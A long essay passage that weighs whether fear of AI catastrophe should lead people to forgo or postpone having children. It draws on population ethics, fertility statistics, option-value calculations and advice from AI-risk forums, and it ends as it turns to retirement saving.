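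Mogensen's example involves several people and no uncertainty, but the reasoning extends to a single child and a gamble. Suppose the options are to have no child, to have a child who is certain to have a welfare of 1, or to have a child with a 99% chance of 5 and a 1% chance of −1. The gamble's expected welfare is 4.94, so anyone who ranks gambles by expected value will think it better for the child than a certain 1. Having no child is not better than the certain 1, so it can't be better than the gamble. The argument fails if the bad outcome is bad enough. If it is −1,000, for example, the gamble's expected welfare is about −5.

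Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that if adding a life is neutral, its neutrality can cancel out good effects as well as bad ones. A couple who accept the asymmetry therefore cannot be sure that having a child makes the world better, even if the child would delight its grandparents. The asymmetry permits them to have the child or not.

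### Benatar on pleasure and pain

David Benatar, of the University of Cape Town, thinks coming into existence is always a harm, with or without AI. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he defends an argument that compares a person existing with the same person never existing.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

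Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing because it avoids pain. The pleasures of existing give it no matching advantage, because nobody misses out on them if the person never exists. He concludes that never existing is better, however happy the life and however slight its pain.

He knows that people who dislike the conclusion will reject the table, so he argues that the table best explains four common judgements. The first is that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. The second is that it is odd to have a child for the child's own benefit, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer. The third is that we can regret a suffering child's birth for that child's sake, but if a happy child was never born, we cannot regret that for the child's sake. The fourth is that we are sad for people suffering far away, but not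 for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

In *Is Having Children Always Wrong?*, Weinberg agrees with Benatar that life is extremely risky but denies that non-existence can be good or bad for anyone. She thinks the common judgements can be explained more simply by the fact that only someone who exists at some point has interests. Benatar answers that she applies this fact selectively. If a couple created a happy person, that person would have interests, which the couple would have advanced.

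Mogensen accepts the whole of Benatar's table but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows from it. Suppose one life has a welfare of 5 in one half and −1 in the other, while another has a welfare of 1 in both halves and no pain. Benatar accepts that the painless life is no worse than never existing. Most people would think the first life better than the painless one, because its happiness far outweighs its suffering. If so, the first life can't be worse than never existing either. To reject this argument, Benatar would have to deny that later happiness can ever make up for earlier pain, and very few people believe that about their own lives.

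Even if Benatar were right, his argument would not explain why AI should change anyone's mind about having children. It implies that people should have no children even in the safest world, and the danger from AI gives people who reject the argument no reason to accept it.

### Shiffrin on harm without consent

Vance and Lo Sapio (2024), in *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance*, both set out an argument Shiffrin published in 1999. A rescuer may break a drowning person's arm while pulling them from a river, without asking first. But nobody may drop gold bars from a helicopter onto poor children and break their arms, even if the gold makes them rich. Lo Sapio gives a similar pair of cases, in which someone breaks a person's arm either to free them from a car about to explode or to improve their memory.

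Shiffrin explains the difference by the kind of benefit. The rescuer prevents a greater harm, while the gold is a *pure benefit*, a good thing that doesn't save anyone from harm. A child's life is also a pure benefit, because the child wasn't in a worse condition before coming into existence. Parents therefore resemble the helicopter pilot, because they give something good but impose serious harms with it, including the fear of death and death itself.

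Parents often reply that the child would have agreed. According to Vance, Shiffrin thinks we can most easily presume consent when the harm is minor, is temporary or reversible, and prevents a greater harm, and when we know something about the person's values and attitude to risk. A rescuer can often meet these conditions, but someone creating a child cannot. This is more obvious if the child might die in an AI catastrophe, because that harm is severe and permanent.

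The philosopher David DeGrazia answers that parents often impose burdens on children for the sake of pure benefits, such as when they push a child to become a musician or an athlete. They also expose children to danger, for instance by letting them ride in cars, and most people do not blame them for it. Vance concedes that parents may impose small burdens and risks, but not severe ones. A better reply is that consent protects people's authority over the lives they already have. The children under the helicopter had lives that the pilot could have left alone, but before conception there is nobody to leave alone. Jensen similarly says that people who do not exist cannot be deprived of a chance to consent.

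This reply does not permit parents to impose any risk they like, because the kindergarten bomb shows that an act can wrong someone who did not exist when it was done. But Shiffrin claims only that procreation has a wrongful element and involves serious moral hazards, not that it is wrong all things considered. Her main purpose was to argue that seriously harmed children should be able to sue their parents. Her argument is best understood as the claim that parents need a good justification for the risks they impose.

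### Vance on the risk of severe harm

Chad Vance accepts that most human lives are worth living but argues that having children is still wrong. He imagines a world where everyone dies at 40. Barry, an amateur gene editor, releases a virus that gives people another 80 years on average, knowing that a quarter of them will develop a debilitating disease, become violent or suicidal, or suffer something equally terrible. Vance expects most readers to condemn Barry even if nearly everyone gains overall, and he argues that parents do the same thing to their children.

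To make the comparison, Vance estimates the risk for the United States from published statistics. His list includes an 8.5% chance of disabling chronic pain, a 12% chance of being raped, a 29% chance of severe physical violence from a partner and a 0.65% chance of dying before the age of five. It also includes harms the child may do to others, such as a 3% chance of becoming a rapist. The items add up to 81.2%, but many overlap, so he settles on "at least 25%" as a conservative estimate.

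Vance then borrows Benatar's distinction between a life worth living and a *life worth starting*, which Vance calls a life worth initiating. A person born without legs may have a very good life, but a couple who deliberately chose such an embryo would seem callous. Vance infers that parents owe a child a very high chance of a life that is more than just worth living, and that a 25% chance of something horrific breaks that duty. For readers who are still unsure, he appeals to caution. Someone operating a car crusher who thinks there is a 25% chance that a child is in the next car should not crush it. Likewise, he argues, people who doubt whether procreation is permissible should refrain, since refraining is clearly permissible.

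Vance's argument depends mostly on how bad a harm must be to make a life a mistake to start. The 25% figure depends heavily on the 29% for partner violence, which covers anything from being hit once with a fist to an attempted strangling. No other harm to the child on the list exceeds 12%, so if a single blow in adulthood does not make a life a mistake to start, the total depends on how much the harms overlap, which Vance does not measure. He uses Harman's case to answer the objection that many people who have suffered these things are glad to be alive. In that case, a woman is glad of the outcome of a rape but was still wronged. However, the rape is wrong whatever comes of it, while it is still in dispute whether parents do wrong by having a child. The appeal to caution also leaves out what people give up. Stopping a car crusher takes a few minutes, but someone who gives up parenthood can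 lose the thing they most wanted from life.

Vance's argument is more relevant to AI than Benatar's because it comes in degrees. He thinks parents in a war zone have stronger reasons to refrain than parents elsewhere, and that if people made the world safe enough, procreation could become permissible. A 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before the age of ten would be by far the largest cause of early death on his list. Someone who thinks the ordinary risks of life acceptable, but only just, could reasonably decide that AI makes them too high. (Vance has a separate objection to procreation in rich countries, which concerns the environmental damage the child would do.)

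### Weinberg's test

Magnusson (2022), in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, notes that people normally judge a risky act by the size of the possible harm, its probability and the justification for the risk. He thinks Benatar's comparison of procreation to Russian roulette fails as a general argument against having children. He sees more promise in the argument that the risks lack sufficient justification because they serve no essential interest of the child.

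Weinberg bases the justification for having children on the parents' interest and limits it by the child's interest. Her test, as Jensen quotes it, is that people may have a child when it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children at that risk. They must also want to raise, love and nurture the child. The test follows the tradition of John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would have. In *Procreative Justice*, an earlier statement of Weinberg's theory, the people choosing the rules know that they will be born as children and may later want children of their own.

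The test rules out having a child at high risk of Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease of the nervous system, or of Huntington's disease, but allows it when the risk is of colour-blindness or depression. In Quartz's *When is it immoral to have children*, Weinberg says her theory "errs on the side of permissibility" because reasonable people differ about which risks are worth taking. According to Public Discourse, a 1% risk of schizophrenia might be acceptable for one child but not for five, because parents gain most of what is special about parenthood with their first.

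Jensen objects that Weinberg never explains why a 25% chance of a disease should be too high and a 5% chance acceptable. The same explanation is missing for AI, where forecasters also disagree about the percentage. The test is still useful because a prospective parent has to say exactly what the child would be at risk of in order to apply it.

### Three ways the world could end for a ten-year-old

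*Painless extinction.* In this case, everyone dies at once, without warning. Whether it is unfair to have a child who would die this way at ten depends on what one compares the ten years with. Wise compares them with never existing, and would have the child even if she knew the date. Weinberg's test assumes that you will exist anyway, so it compares them with an ordinary life. Under that test, accepting certain death at ten would be irrational, because the person would lose some 70 years and would never grow up to use the permission to have children, which is all they get in return. If the risk is 10%, the person has a 90% chance of growing up with that freedom. Accepting that risk isn't obviously irrational, and children born in 1800 faced worse odds.

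The assumption that you will exist anyway makes sense for Tay-Sachs, because you can imagine being born to one of the many couples who do not carry the gene. It makes less sense for a danger to every child on Earth, because if nobody had children while AI was dangerous, no one would be born into a safer family instead. For a worldwide risk of painless death, Wise's comparison with never existing seems more natural, and on that comparison the child is not wronged.

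*Violent collapse.* The child has the same number of years, but they end in hunger, disease and terror. The answer here depends on whether the good years make up for the suffering, and that depends mostly on how long the collapse lasts. If the child has nine and a half good years and six terrible months, an average terrible day would have to be 19 times as bad as an average good day was good to cancel out the good years. If the collapse began when the child was seven and lasted three years, it would have to be only about two and a third times as bad.

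Weinberg wrote in Quartz that if a forecast of climate apocalypse was right, "we have no moral business creating more people to suffer through it". Parents can reduce many ordinary risks by choosing a good partner or moving to a better school district, but they can't protect a child from a disaster that strikes everyone. She also warned that forecasts of disaster can be wrong, citing Thomas Malthus's 1798 prediction that population would outrun the food supply and the expectation in the 1890s that London would disappear under horse manure. Her conclusion was about a catastrophe that was certain to come, so it doesn't settle what to do about one that is 5% or 10% likely.

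Weinberg's discussion of Tay-Sachs is a better guide to the reason for the verdict. In *I am Rivka Weinberg, philosopher and author*, she says that carriers should avoid having a child who will "suffer so terribly", so her concern there is the suffering and not only the early death. A child with the usual form of the disease starts to decline in infancy and has few good years. A child who is healthy and happy until the age of ten and then suffers for a few weeks has had a very different life.

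*Lasting oppression.* In this future, the child survives, but an AI system or the people who control one keep everyone in misery for decades. Wise's argument doesn't apply here, because she assumed that death was the worst that could happen. The non-identity problem doesn't provide a defense either, since having a child can wrong the child if its life is bad enough. Weinberg counts freedom from oppression among the goods that parents owe a child, and Jensen notes that Weinberg mentions slavery as a condition in which a life could be objectively bad. If this future were likely, nearly everyone in the debate would agree that people should not have children.

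A miserable life for the child is probably unlikely, but nobody has a good estimate of how unlikely. The AI Impacts figure does not separate disempowerment from extinction, and disempowerment would not necessarily make people miserable. Many people who have lived under dictators have been glad to be alive.

This case depends on how much weight to give a small chance of something terrible. Suppose a child has a 99% chance of 80 good years and a 1% chance of ten good years followed by 70 years of misery. The child's expected welfare is positive unless each year of misery is more than 113 times as bad as a good year is good. If the chance of misery is 10%, the figure falls to about ten. It also falls if the misery lasts longer. If an AI could keep people alive for a thousand years of misery, the figure would be only about eight, even at a 1% chance.

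These calculations assume that happiness and misery can be added up and weighed against each other, which some people deny when the misery is extreme. Someone who thinks no amount of ordinary happiness could justify a risk of torture has a reason not to have children that is separate from any forecast of early death. They should also ask whether they apply the same standard to the torture people already inflict on each other, which Benatar and Vance both think should stop us from having children.

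### Is dying at ten worse than never existing?

According to Mogensen, the most widely accepted account of why death is bad is that it deprives a person of the life they would otherwise have had. A death harms someone to the extent that their life would have been better if they had not died then. On this account, a girl who dies at ten instead of 80 loses far more than a woman who dies at 79 instead of 80.

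A good ten-year life is not worse for her than never existing, even though her early death is a great loss. The loss is large only because her life was good and would have gone on being good. If she had never existed, she would have missed the ten years she had as well as the future ones. Strictly speaking, there would have been nobody to miss anything, so a philosopher who thinks existence can't be compared with non-existence will say that neither is better for her.

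The account also needs a rule for imagining the life she would have had. Mogensen uses an example from McMahan in which a young person steps off the kerb and is killed by a bus. If we imagine only the smallest change, in which the bus hits her but she dies of her injuries a few weeks later, her death on the day seems to deprive her of very little. McMahan suggests imagining that the accident never happened. For an AI catastrophe, that means imagining the ten-year-old living to old age, and whoever caused the catastrophe would be responsible for depriving her of that life. Her parents could never have offered her that life, because they could choose only between having a child who faced the danger and having no child at that time.

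One respectable theory, critical-level utilitarianism, can imply that a short good life should not be started. It holds that adding a person makes the world better only if their lifetime welfare is above some positive level. The philosopher John Broome has linked such a level to the value of a long life. In Mogensen's illustration, one life with a welfare of 10 is better than two lives half as long with a welfare of 5 each. If each good year counts as 1 and the level is 15, adding a child who dies after ten good years makes the world worse by 5.

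But that verdict is about the world, and the child would have no complaint. The theory also applies to the whole gamble, not only its worst outcome. If the child has a 10% chance of dying at ten and a 90% chance of reaching 80, the child's life is expected to make the world better by 58 on the same scale. This argument would count against having a child only if a couple were more than 90% sure of an early catastrophe.

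### The parents' fear is a separate reason

People who say it would be unfair to the child are sometimes describing what it would be like to be the parent. They may expect to mourn their baby while watching it sleep, or to be unable to enjoy a birthday without counting how many are left. In a sudden extinction the parents would not outlive the child, so they would feel most of this grief before the catastrophe, and they would feel it even if the catastrophe never happened.

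That is a good reason not to have a child, but it concerns the parents' interests rather than the child's. It holds even if a short life isn't bad for the person who lives it, and even if the child would be happy. Separating the two concerns also helps a couple see what might change their minds. Better evidence about oppressive futures would matter to someone who fears for the child. Someone who fears living with dread might be helped more by other parents with the same worries, or by treatment for anxiety.

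The parents' feelings do matter in Weinberg's test, because she justifies the risk to the child partly by the value to the parents of raising it. If dread would spoil the relationship for them, the risk is harder to justify. A parent's fear can also affect the child if the parent cannot hide it. Wise says little to her children about AI, though one of them used to check the window for asteroids after learning what happened to the dinosaurs. She has responded to the danger from AI by hugging her children more and taking them on more trips, even when it means missing school.

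A couple who decide against having a child because they could not bear the fear need not prove that the child would have been wronged. According to the procreation asymmetry, they owe nothing to a child who will never exist, and their own unhappiness is enough reason not to have one.

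## Does it make sense to postpone having a child?

Couples who fear what AI may do to a child often decide to postpone having one rather than rule it out. For years the two decisions look the same from outside, but they need different reasons. Kokotajlo decided against a second child, while the LessWrong reader who hopes to become a parent once AI has made the world safe is betting that the danger will pass while they can still have one.

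A couple who postpone having a child should be able to name what they are waiting to find out. If nothing they could learn in the next five years would persuade them to go ahead, they have already decided against having a child and can start planning a life without one. If they would go ahead whatever they learned, they gain nothing by waiting and will be older when the child is born.

### What a couple gains by waiting

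*Option value* is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. A person who moves to a new city may rent for a year before buying a house, to find out whether they like living there. A couple who postpone having a child also keep their choice open, since they can usually still have a baby next year but could never undo a birth. Unlike the renter, they become less able to take the option as they age.

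Whether the wait is worth it depends on four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that news during the wait shows that a birth would have been a mistake
- *L*, the loss the couple then avoid
- *f*, the fall in their chance of having the child they want
- *B*, the value of that child to everyone concerned

Waiting pays if *q* × *L* is greater than *f* × *B*.

The rule is a simplification. If *p* is the chance of having a child by starting now, then starting now is worth *p* × [(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *L*], and waiting is worth (*p* − *f*) × (1 − *q*) × *B*. Waiting is better when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *f* × (1 − *q*) × *B*, which is close to the short rule when *p* is near 1 and *q* is small. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry would leave the child's own happiness out of *B*, which reduces the expected loss from waiting.

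Postponing also shortens the time a parent and child have together. A mother who dies at 85 has 55 years with a child born when she is 30 and 50 with a child born when she is 35. If she expects everyone to die in ten years, waiting five years halves the time she would have with the child.

### Which fears make waiting worthwhile

Most people who postpone having a child because of AI are worried about extinction, but extinction gives them little reason to wait. If a short good life is worth starting, as Wise believes, then learning that extinction is near does not show that the birth was a mistake. *L* is therefore close to zero for the child, however large *q* is. The catastrophe also can't provide useful information, because nobody would be left to act on it.

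Comparing expected years of life gives the same answer. If there is a 10% risk of extinction in the next decade and none afterwards, a child born now can expect to live 72.5 years. A child born in ten years would live to 80, but there is only a 90% chance that anyone will be alive to have that child, so the expectation is 72 years. Waiting gives the lower figure because, if extinction comes within the decade, the child born now has a short life and the later child is never born. If the risk is instead 10% in every decade, a child born now can expect 54 years, and waiting reduces that to less than 49 because the later child faces the same yearly risk and may never be born.

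*L* isn't quite zero for the parents. Several parents on LessWrong pointed out that the hard part of raising a child comes early and the rewards grow over time. One of them, who had worked for about four years at Soares's institute and was expecting a baby, thought anyone who assigned a substantial probability to disaster within two years had a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant. That reason weakens quickly if disaster is expected later.

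*L* is substantial for other fears. A couple who wait and learn that an oppressive AI-run future has become likely could avoid having a child who would suffer for decades, and *L* would then be many times *B*. Job loss is a smaller harm but a likelier one. A couple who lose their income before having a child can wait until they have another source of money, rather than have a child they may have to raise in poverty. Some people don't yet know whether they could live with the fear. If they could find out after a year of therapy or calmer news, they have a reason to wait, even if the child would have been perfectly happy.

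### How fast the chance of a child falls

Fertility declines slowly in a woman's early thirties and quickly around 40. According to *Knowledge about the impact of age on fertility*, a woman under 30 has an 85% chance of conceiving within a year. The one-year chances in the table come from that review, and the other figures come from *Realizing a desired family size* (Habbema, Eijkemans and colleagues, 2015).

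| Woman's age | Conceives within a year | Pregnancy ends in miscarriage | Permanently sterile | First IVF cycle succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 15% | 2% | 35% |
| 35 | 66% | 18% | 5% | 30% |
| 40 | 44% | 25% | 17% | 15% |
| 45 | – | almost 35% | 55% | 5% |

IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, fails most often for older women, who need it most, because it normally uses their own ageing eggs. The IVF column gives Dutch results from 2013, so clinics may do somewhat better today.

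Habbema and colleagues estimated how late a couple can start trying and still have the number of children they want, whereas most research on age and fertility stops at the first pregnancy. They simulated 10,000 couples month by month. Each couple had its own starting fertility, with an average 23% chance of conceiving per cycle when the woman was in her twenties, and the chances of miscarriage and sterility rose with her age. Couples who did not conceive within a set period could try up to three cycles of IVF. After each birth, couples waited 15 months before trying again.

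The answer depends on how much the couple want children. The researchers set the standard at a 90% chance of success for people who consider a family very important, 75% for people who want children but wouldn't do everything possible to have them, and 50% for people who would be content either way. The table gives the oldest age at which the woman can start trying and still have each chance of success.

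| Chance wanted | One child | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, without IVF | 32 | 27 | 23 |
| 90%, with IVF | 35 | 31 | 28 |
| 75%, without IVF | 37 | 34 | 31 |
| 75%, with IVF | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| 50%, without IVF | 41 | 38 | 35 |
| 50%, with IVF | 42 | 39 | 36 |

The number of children a woman wants matters as much as her age. A 31-year-old who wants one child can wait several years, but if she wants a 90% chance of having two, she can't wait any longer to start trying, even if she is willing to use IVF. For women who start trying between 30 and 40, IVF raises the chance of having two children by only six to eight percentage points. Most couples who turn out to need IVF never have it, and many who begin give up before the third cycle.

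These couples are simulated, and Habbema and colleagues say that following real ones for many years would have been more convincing. When they raised IVF success by a quarter, the latest starting age moved by two years at most, so better clinics since 2013 probably haven't changed these ages much. Assuming more sterility among young women had a larger effect. With that assumption, couples who wanted a 90% chance and rejected IVF had to start three or four years earlier. The ages are also averages for couples who know nothing about their own fertility, and a medical examination can give a couple a much better estimate.

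Many young people overestimate both their chance of conceiving naturally after 35 and how well IVF works. Others think 40 is a deadline, but an average woman of 40 still has a better than even chance of conceiving naturally and having a baby. The man's age matters much less unless he is far older than his partner.

Freezing eggs stops them ageing, so it reduces *f*, but it doesn't guarantee a child. Doctors at New York University's fertility centre reported in 2022 that about 39% of women who came back to use their frozen eggs had a baby from them. Among those who were under 38 when they froze their eggs, about half did. Women who froze young and had 20 or more mature eggs to thaw did considerably better.

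### Waiting five years at 30 and at 37

Suppose two women, aged 30 and 37, each want one child, would accept IVF, and are thinking of waiting five years to see what happens with AI.

Habbema and colleagues estimate that a woman who starts trying at 35 has a 90% chance of having a child, falling to 75% at 39 and 50% at 42. At 30 the chance must be above 90%, and 95% is a reasonable guess. At 37 it is about 82%, halfway between the figures for 35 and 39. We also assume that each woman will live to 85 and that half of *B* depends on how long mother and child have together.

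| | From 30 to 35 | From 37 to 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a child if she starts now | 95% | 82% |
| Chance if she waits | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of the lower chance | 0.05 × *B* | 0.32 × *B* |
| Cost of fewer shared years | 0.04 × *B* | 0.03 × *B* |
| Total cost of waiting | 0.09 × *B* | 0.35 × *B* |

The older woman loses about four times as much by waiting the same length of time. To decide whether to wait, each woman has to estimate *q* and *L* for the thing she fears. The guesses below are only illustrations. *L* is in units of *B*, so an *L* of 1 means a mistake as bad as having a wanted child is good.

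| Fear | *q* | *L* | *q* × *L* | Worth waiting at 30? | Worth waiting at 37? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Poverty after job loss | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 | No | No |
| Unbearable dread | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Decades of misery | 2% | 10 | 0.20 | Yes | No |

The guess about misery matters most. If the woman of 37 thought there was a 5% chance of such news within five years, *q* × *L* would be 0.5 and she should wait as well. But *q* is the chance that she learns in time, from evidence good enough to act on, that the world will become miserable, not just the chance that it will. Researchers' estimates of the risk still differ by more than a factor of ten, and after five more years of argument she might be just as unsure at 42 as she is now.

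Freezing eggs could change the answer for her. If she froze eggs at 37 and they gave her an independent 50% chance of a child, her chance after the wait would be about 75% instead of 50%, and waiting would lower her chances by seven points instead of 32. That is optimistic, since the same problem may prevent both methods from working, but even half the improvement would reduce her total loss from waiting to about 0.23 × *B*. She would then have reason to wait if she feared misery slightly more than the table assumes. A woman who wants two children loses more by waiting at either age. With IVF, her chance of having both is just over 90% if she starts at 30, 80% at 35, and well under 50% at 42.

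Neither woman has to commit to a five-year delay all at once. For the woman of 37, waiting one year lowers her chance of having a child by about four percentage points, and by 40 each further year lowers it by about eight. She could set a date for deciding and wait until then to learn something specific, such as whether her job survives a reorganisation. The woman of 30 can leave the date more open, though not for a decade.

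### Can anyone know what a child is worth to them?

The rule needs a figure for *B*, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have never had a child can't supply one. She makes this argument in the essay *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* and the book *Transformative Experience*.

Paul starts from a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary may know every physical fact about colour, but until she leaves the room she doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't say how much she will value seeing it. Paul thinks that having a child resembles leaving the room, because a person learns what it is like to love their own child only by having one. The experience also changes what the parent cares about. A woman who now puts her career first may, a year later, sincerely put her baby first, and it is unclear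 which of those priorities she should use to decide today.

Paul concludes that nobody can choose rationally by imagining what parenthood would be like and comparing it with life without children. This also applies to people who decide against parenthood because they imagine they would hate it. Her critics reply that a couple can ask parents or consult surveys of parents' satisfaction, much as people choose a medicine they haven't tried. Paul answers that averages are a poor guide to how a particular person would find parenthood, and that if people overruled their own feelings because of a survey, the choice would hardly be theirs.

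Two women's experiences, both shared on forums where people discuss AI risk, show how badly people can predict *B*. The mother who replied to *Would you have a baby in 2024?* realized within a month of the birth that her estimate had been far too low. Another woman had longed for children since she was about 20, read parenting studies and did her homework beside playgrounds. Then she looked after three families' ordinary children, found bedtime and playing the same game over and over unbearable, and stopped wanting children.

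A parent replied to her that babysitting is a poor trial of parenthood, because hormones and attachment change how people feel about their own children. She answered with a thought experiment about a pill that would make a chore you hate, such as cleaning toilets, feel like the most meaningful thing in your life, so that you spent decades and a fortune on it and never regretted it. She would refuse the pill. The parent replied that a twelve-year-old could refuse puberty on the same grounds.

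Paul's argument implies that waiting is less useful than it seems, because a couple would learn nothing about *B* from five more years of news about AI. The rule is still useful, because they can ask how large *B* would have to be for waiting to be a mistake. For many fears, at 37, it would not have to be very large.

### Advice from the forums

One popular argument on LessWrong holds that a couple has nothing to lose by having a child now. If AI goes well, the child will have a wonderful life. If it goes as badly as Yudkowsky expects, everyone will die whether or not the couple has a baby, so the decision makes no difference. One reader objected that parents who expect their child to die suffer more than people who expect only their own death, and another added that the death might matter to the child.

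Another problem with the argument is that it favours neither having a child now nor waiting. In the wonderful future, a couple who waited could probably have a child then, so they would lose little by not having one now. If the decision makes little difference in either extreme, it is sensible for a couple to decide based on the outcomes in between, which include ordinary life, mass unemployment and oppression.

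Other forum members draw the opposite conclusion from the prospect of a wonderful future. They suggest waiting until after the transition, because a superintelligence that cares about people would surely be able to help a woman of 55 have a baby. If that happened in time, *f* would be zero. But the couple benefit only if transformative AI arrives soon, goes well and makes late childbearing possible. If a woman of 37 gave all that a 30% chance, her 32-point loss would fall to about 22 points, which is still more than most of the fears in the table would justify. She would also have to want the kind of family life such a world offered, which Jurkovic does not.

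The most common advice is to go ahead if you would have wanted a child anyway. The best-known version is in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks an AGI built soon would very likely wipe out everything of value. He still answers "Yes" to the question of whether it makes sense to try to have children, and calls missing out on them "deeply sad". He thinks children make the world and their parents' lives better even if the world then ends, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. He also argues that children give their parents hope and something to protect, and make other people take the parents more seriously.

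His wider argument is that normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks doom is likely and close. A normal future may still happen, and its approach will be stressful for anyone who hasn't prepared for it. People can live as if there were no tomorrow for a day or a month, but he thinks it feels empty after a year or so. Even the shortest timelines he has come across are long enough for people to feel the effects of neglecting the future. One parent on LessWrong asked a reader who was already grieving for children she had not had how she would feel if she gave them up and the catastrophe never came.

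Zvi is right that people who forgo children lose a lot if the future turns out to be normal, and for someone who is 37, that loss usually decides the question. His answer is weaker on bad futures in which people survive. He compares existing for a bit with never existing, but doesn't ask how bad a life would have to be before he would prefer never existing, and a commenter raised the possibility of unimaginable suffering. He also doesn't discuss timing. A couple could accept his "yes" and still wait three years until they have savings, which may well be better advice for 28-year-olds with insecure jobs.

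One parent on a forum argued that people who are going to have children should have them sooner, because a period of very rapid change in AI could demand a lot of their attention, and older children need less of it.

### When a parent works on AI risk

The costs and benefits of waiting discussed so far fall mostly on the family. People whose work might help prevent an AI catastrophe have another reason to hesitate, because raising a child takes time from work that could help everyone else. Kokotajlo stopped at one child for this reason.

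Simple arithmetic shows why some people find the argument so compelling. Suppose a researcher's career would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would save 830 lives on average. If a child took up a quarter of the researcher's working capacity, the researcher would save about 200 fewer. If one accepts these figures, no parent's happiness can outweigh that loss. But the same reasoning would also rule out holidays, hobbies and most friendships, and nobody knows whether a given career reduces the risk at all. Zvi warns that people who enter AI to help usually end up making the systems more capable, which he thinks makes things worse.

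Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in a debate announced in *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk* (2021) that reducing existential risk requires ambitious, world-scale plans. He said that people tend to stop attempting ambitious things once they have children. Children also limit which plans and experiments a person can try.

His opponent was Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. She suspects that much apparent work on AI risk is really an effort to avoid fear or to feel important, and that it achieves far less than work by people who see the problem clearly. She thinks the desire for children is basic to almost everyone, though people are usually more aware of it at 40 than at 30, and that people who act on it have a better chance of doing real work. If she is right that awareness of this desire is usually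 greater at 40, people who postpone in their twenties are also likely to underestimate *B*.

Readers of the announcement looked for evidence and found little. One cited a collection of biographies in which about 27% of famous scientists were unmarried, compared with about 15% of the population. This reader guessed that having children cuts a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40%, with a weaker and less certain effect for men. Another had read about well over a hundred influential people and reported that politicians and entrepreneurs nearly always had children.

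Neither observation is strong evidence. About 85% of people have children, and perhaps half of the rest wanted them, so many successful people would be parents even if having children did their work some harm. Many of the great men on such lists also had wives who did the childcare. According to one reader, the agronomist Norman Borlaug travelled the world while his wife raised the family. The best suggestion was to study people who couldn't have children, because they did not choose childlessness out of devotion to their work, but nobody in the discussion had data on them.

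A year later, Salamon developed her side in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). She accepts that AI may well kill everyone, but argues that large sacrifices make more sense when the deadline is close and people know what to do. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may sensibly skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year should go to bed. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sacrifice a lot to earn the money, because they know that paying will work. Salamon thinks AI risk meets neither condition, since the most dangerous period could be two years away or more than thirty, and nobody has an accurate picture of how to make AI safe. She therefore recommends that people build up general resources, such as friendships, scientific knowledge and the courage to face facts, instead of exhausting themselves on one plan.

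She is "actively not excited" about people shelving their romantic and reproductive goals because they think AI risk demands it. She worries that putting aside one's deepest personal aims damages the capacity to care about anything. She admits that this is probably her hardest opinion to justify, and that it comes partly from watching herself and others.

The woman who stopped wanting children after babysitting had earlier decided against having them for the sake of her charitable work. She said that this decision, more than anything else, brought her close to quitting, because she felt resentful whenever she saw a child. Her case is only one, but it fits what Salamon would predict. Salamon says she often sees burnout among people who work on AI safety, some of whom exhaust themselves in minor internships that could hardly justify it. Many have also told her that they lost the ability to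 keep up a serious hobby. One reader of the essay admitted to finding emergencies attractive because they remove all the difficult choices.

For most people in the field, the better argument against postponing is how long the wait could be. Working flat out and childless for two years is a temporary sacrifice, but doing so until AI is safe may mean thirty years. For a woman of 30, that means deciding never to have children, based on a plan that probably won't last five years. The answer may be different for a few people who are especially well placed to help. Zvi says he can think of very few such people, and tells readers they aren't among them.

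A community that expects its members to forgo children creates a problem, whatever the effect on an individual's work. Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, doubts that becoming a parent makes people more productive but thinks such a norm would be corrosive. A parent replying to *tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that movements that disapprove of having children drive away talented people, though parenthood had not made that parent care more about the distant future. One participant in the Habryka debate suspected that people confuse two questions. Children probably do take time and attention from other large projects, but whether a colleague has them is still nobody else's business.

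## Should AI risk change saving, education and work?

Saving less for retirement out of fear of AI is less risky than delaying children, because someone who saves too little at 30 can usually save more at 40, while a couple who wait too long may never have a child. Some people have acted on this fear by saving less. Soares has not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction in less than a decade.

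### How a risk of extinction changes a savings plan

In the standard economic model, people have saved the right amount when moving one more dollar from this year to next year would leave them no better or worse off. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, add the chance of extinction to this rule. If *h* is the hazard rate, the yearly probability of the catastrophe, the rule is:

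*u′*(spending this year) = *β* × (1 − *h*) × (1 + *r*) × *u′*(spending next year)

The term *u′* is the benefit of spending one more dollar, which shrinks as a person spends more. *β* is a number slightly below 1 that represents impatience, and *r* is the return on savings after inflation.

If savings return 3% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the incentive to save is about the same as with a 2% return and no risk, because 0.99 × 1.03 is about 1.02. With a 7% risk, the incentive is the same as if savings lost about 4% a year. The equivalence is only rough, because a lower return would make savers poorer in old age, while people who survive a risk of extinction still get the full 3% return.

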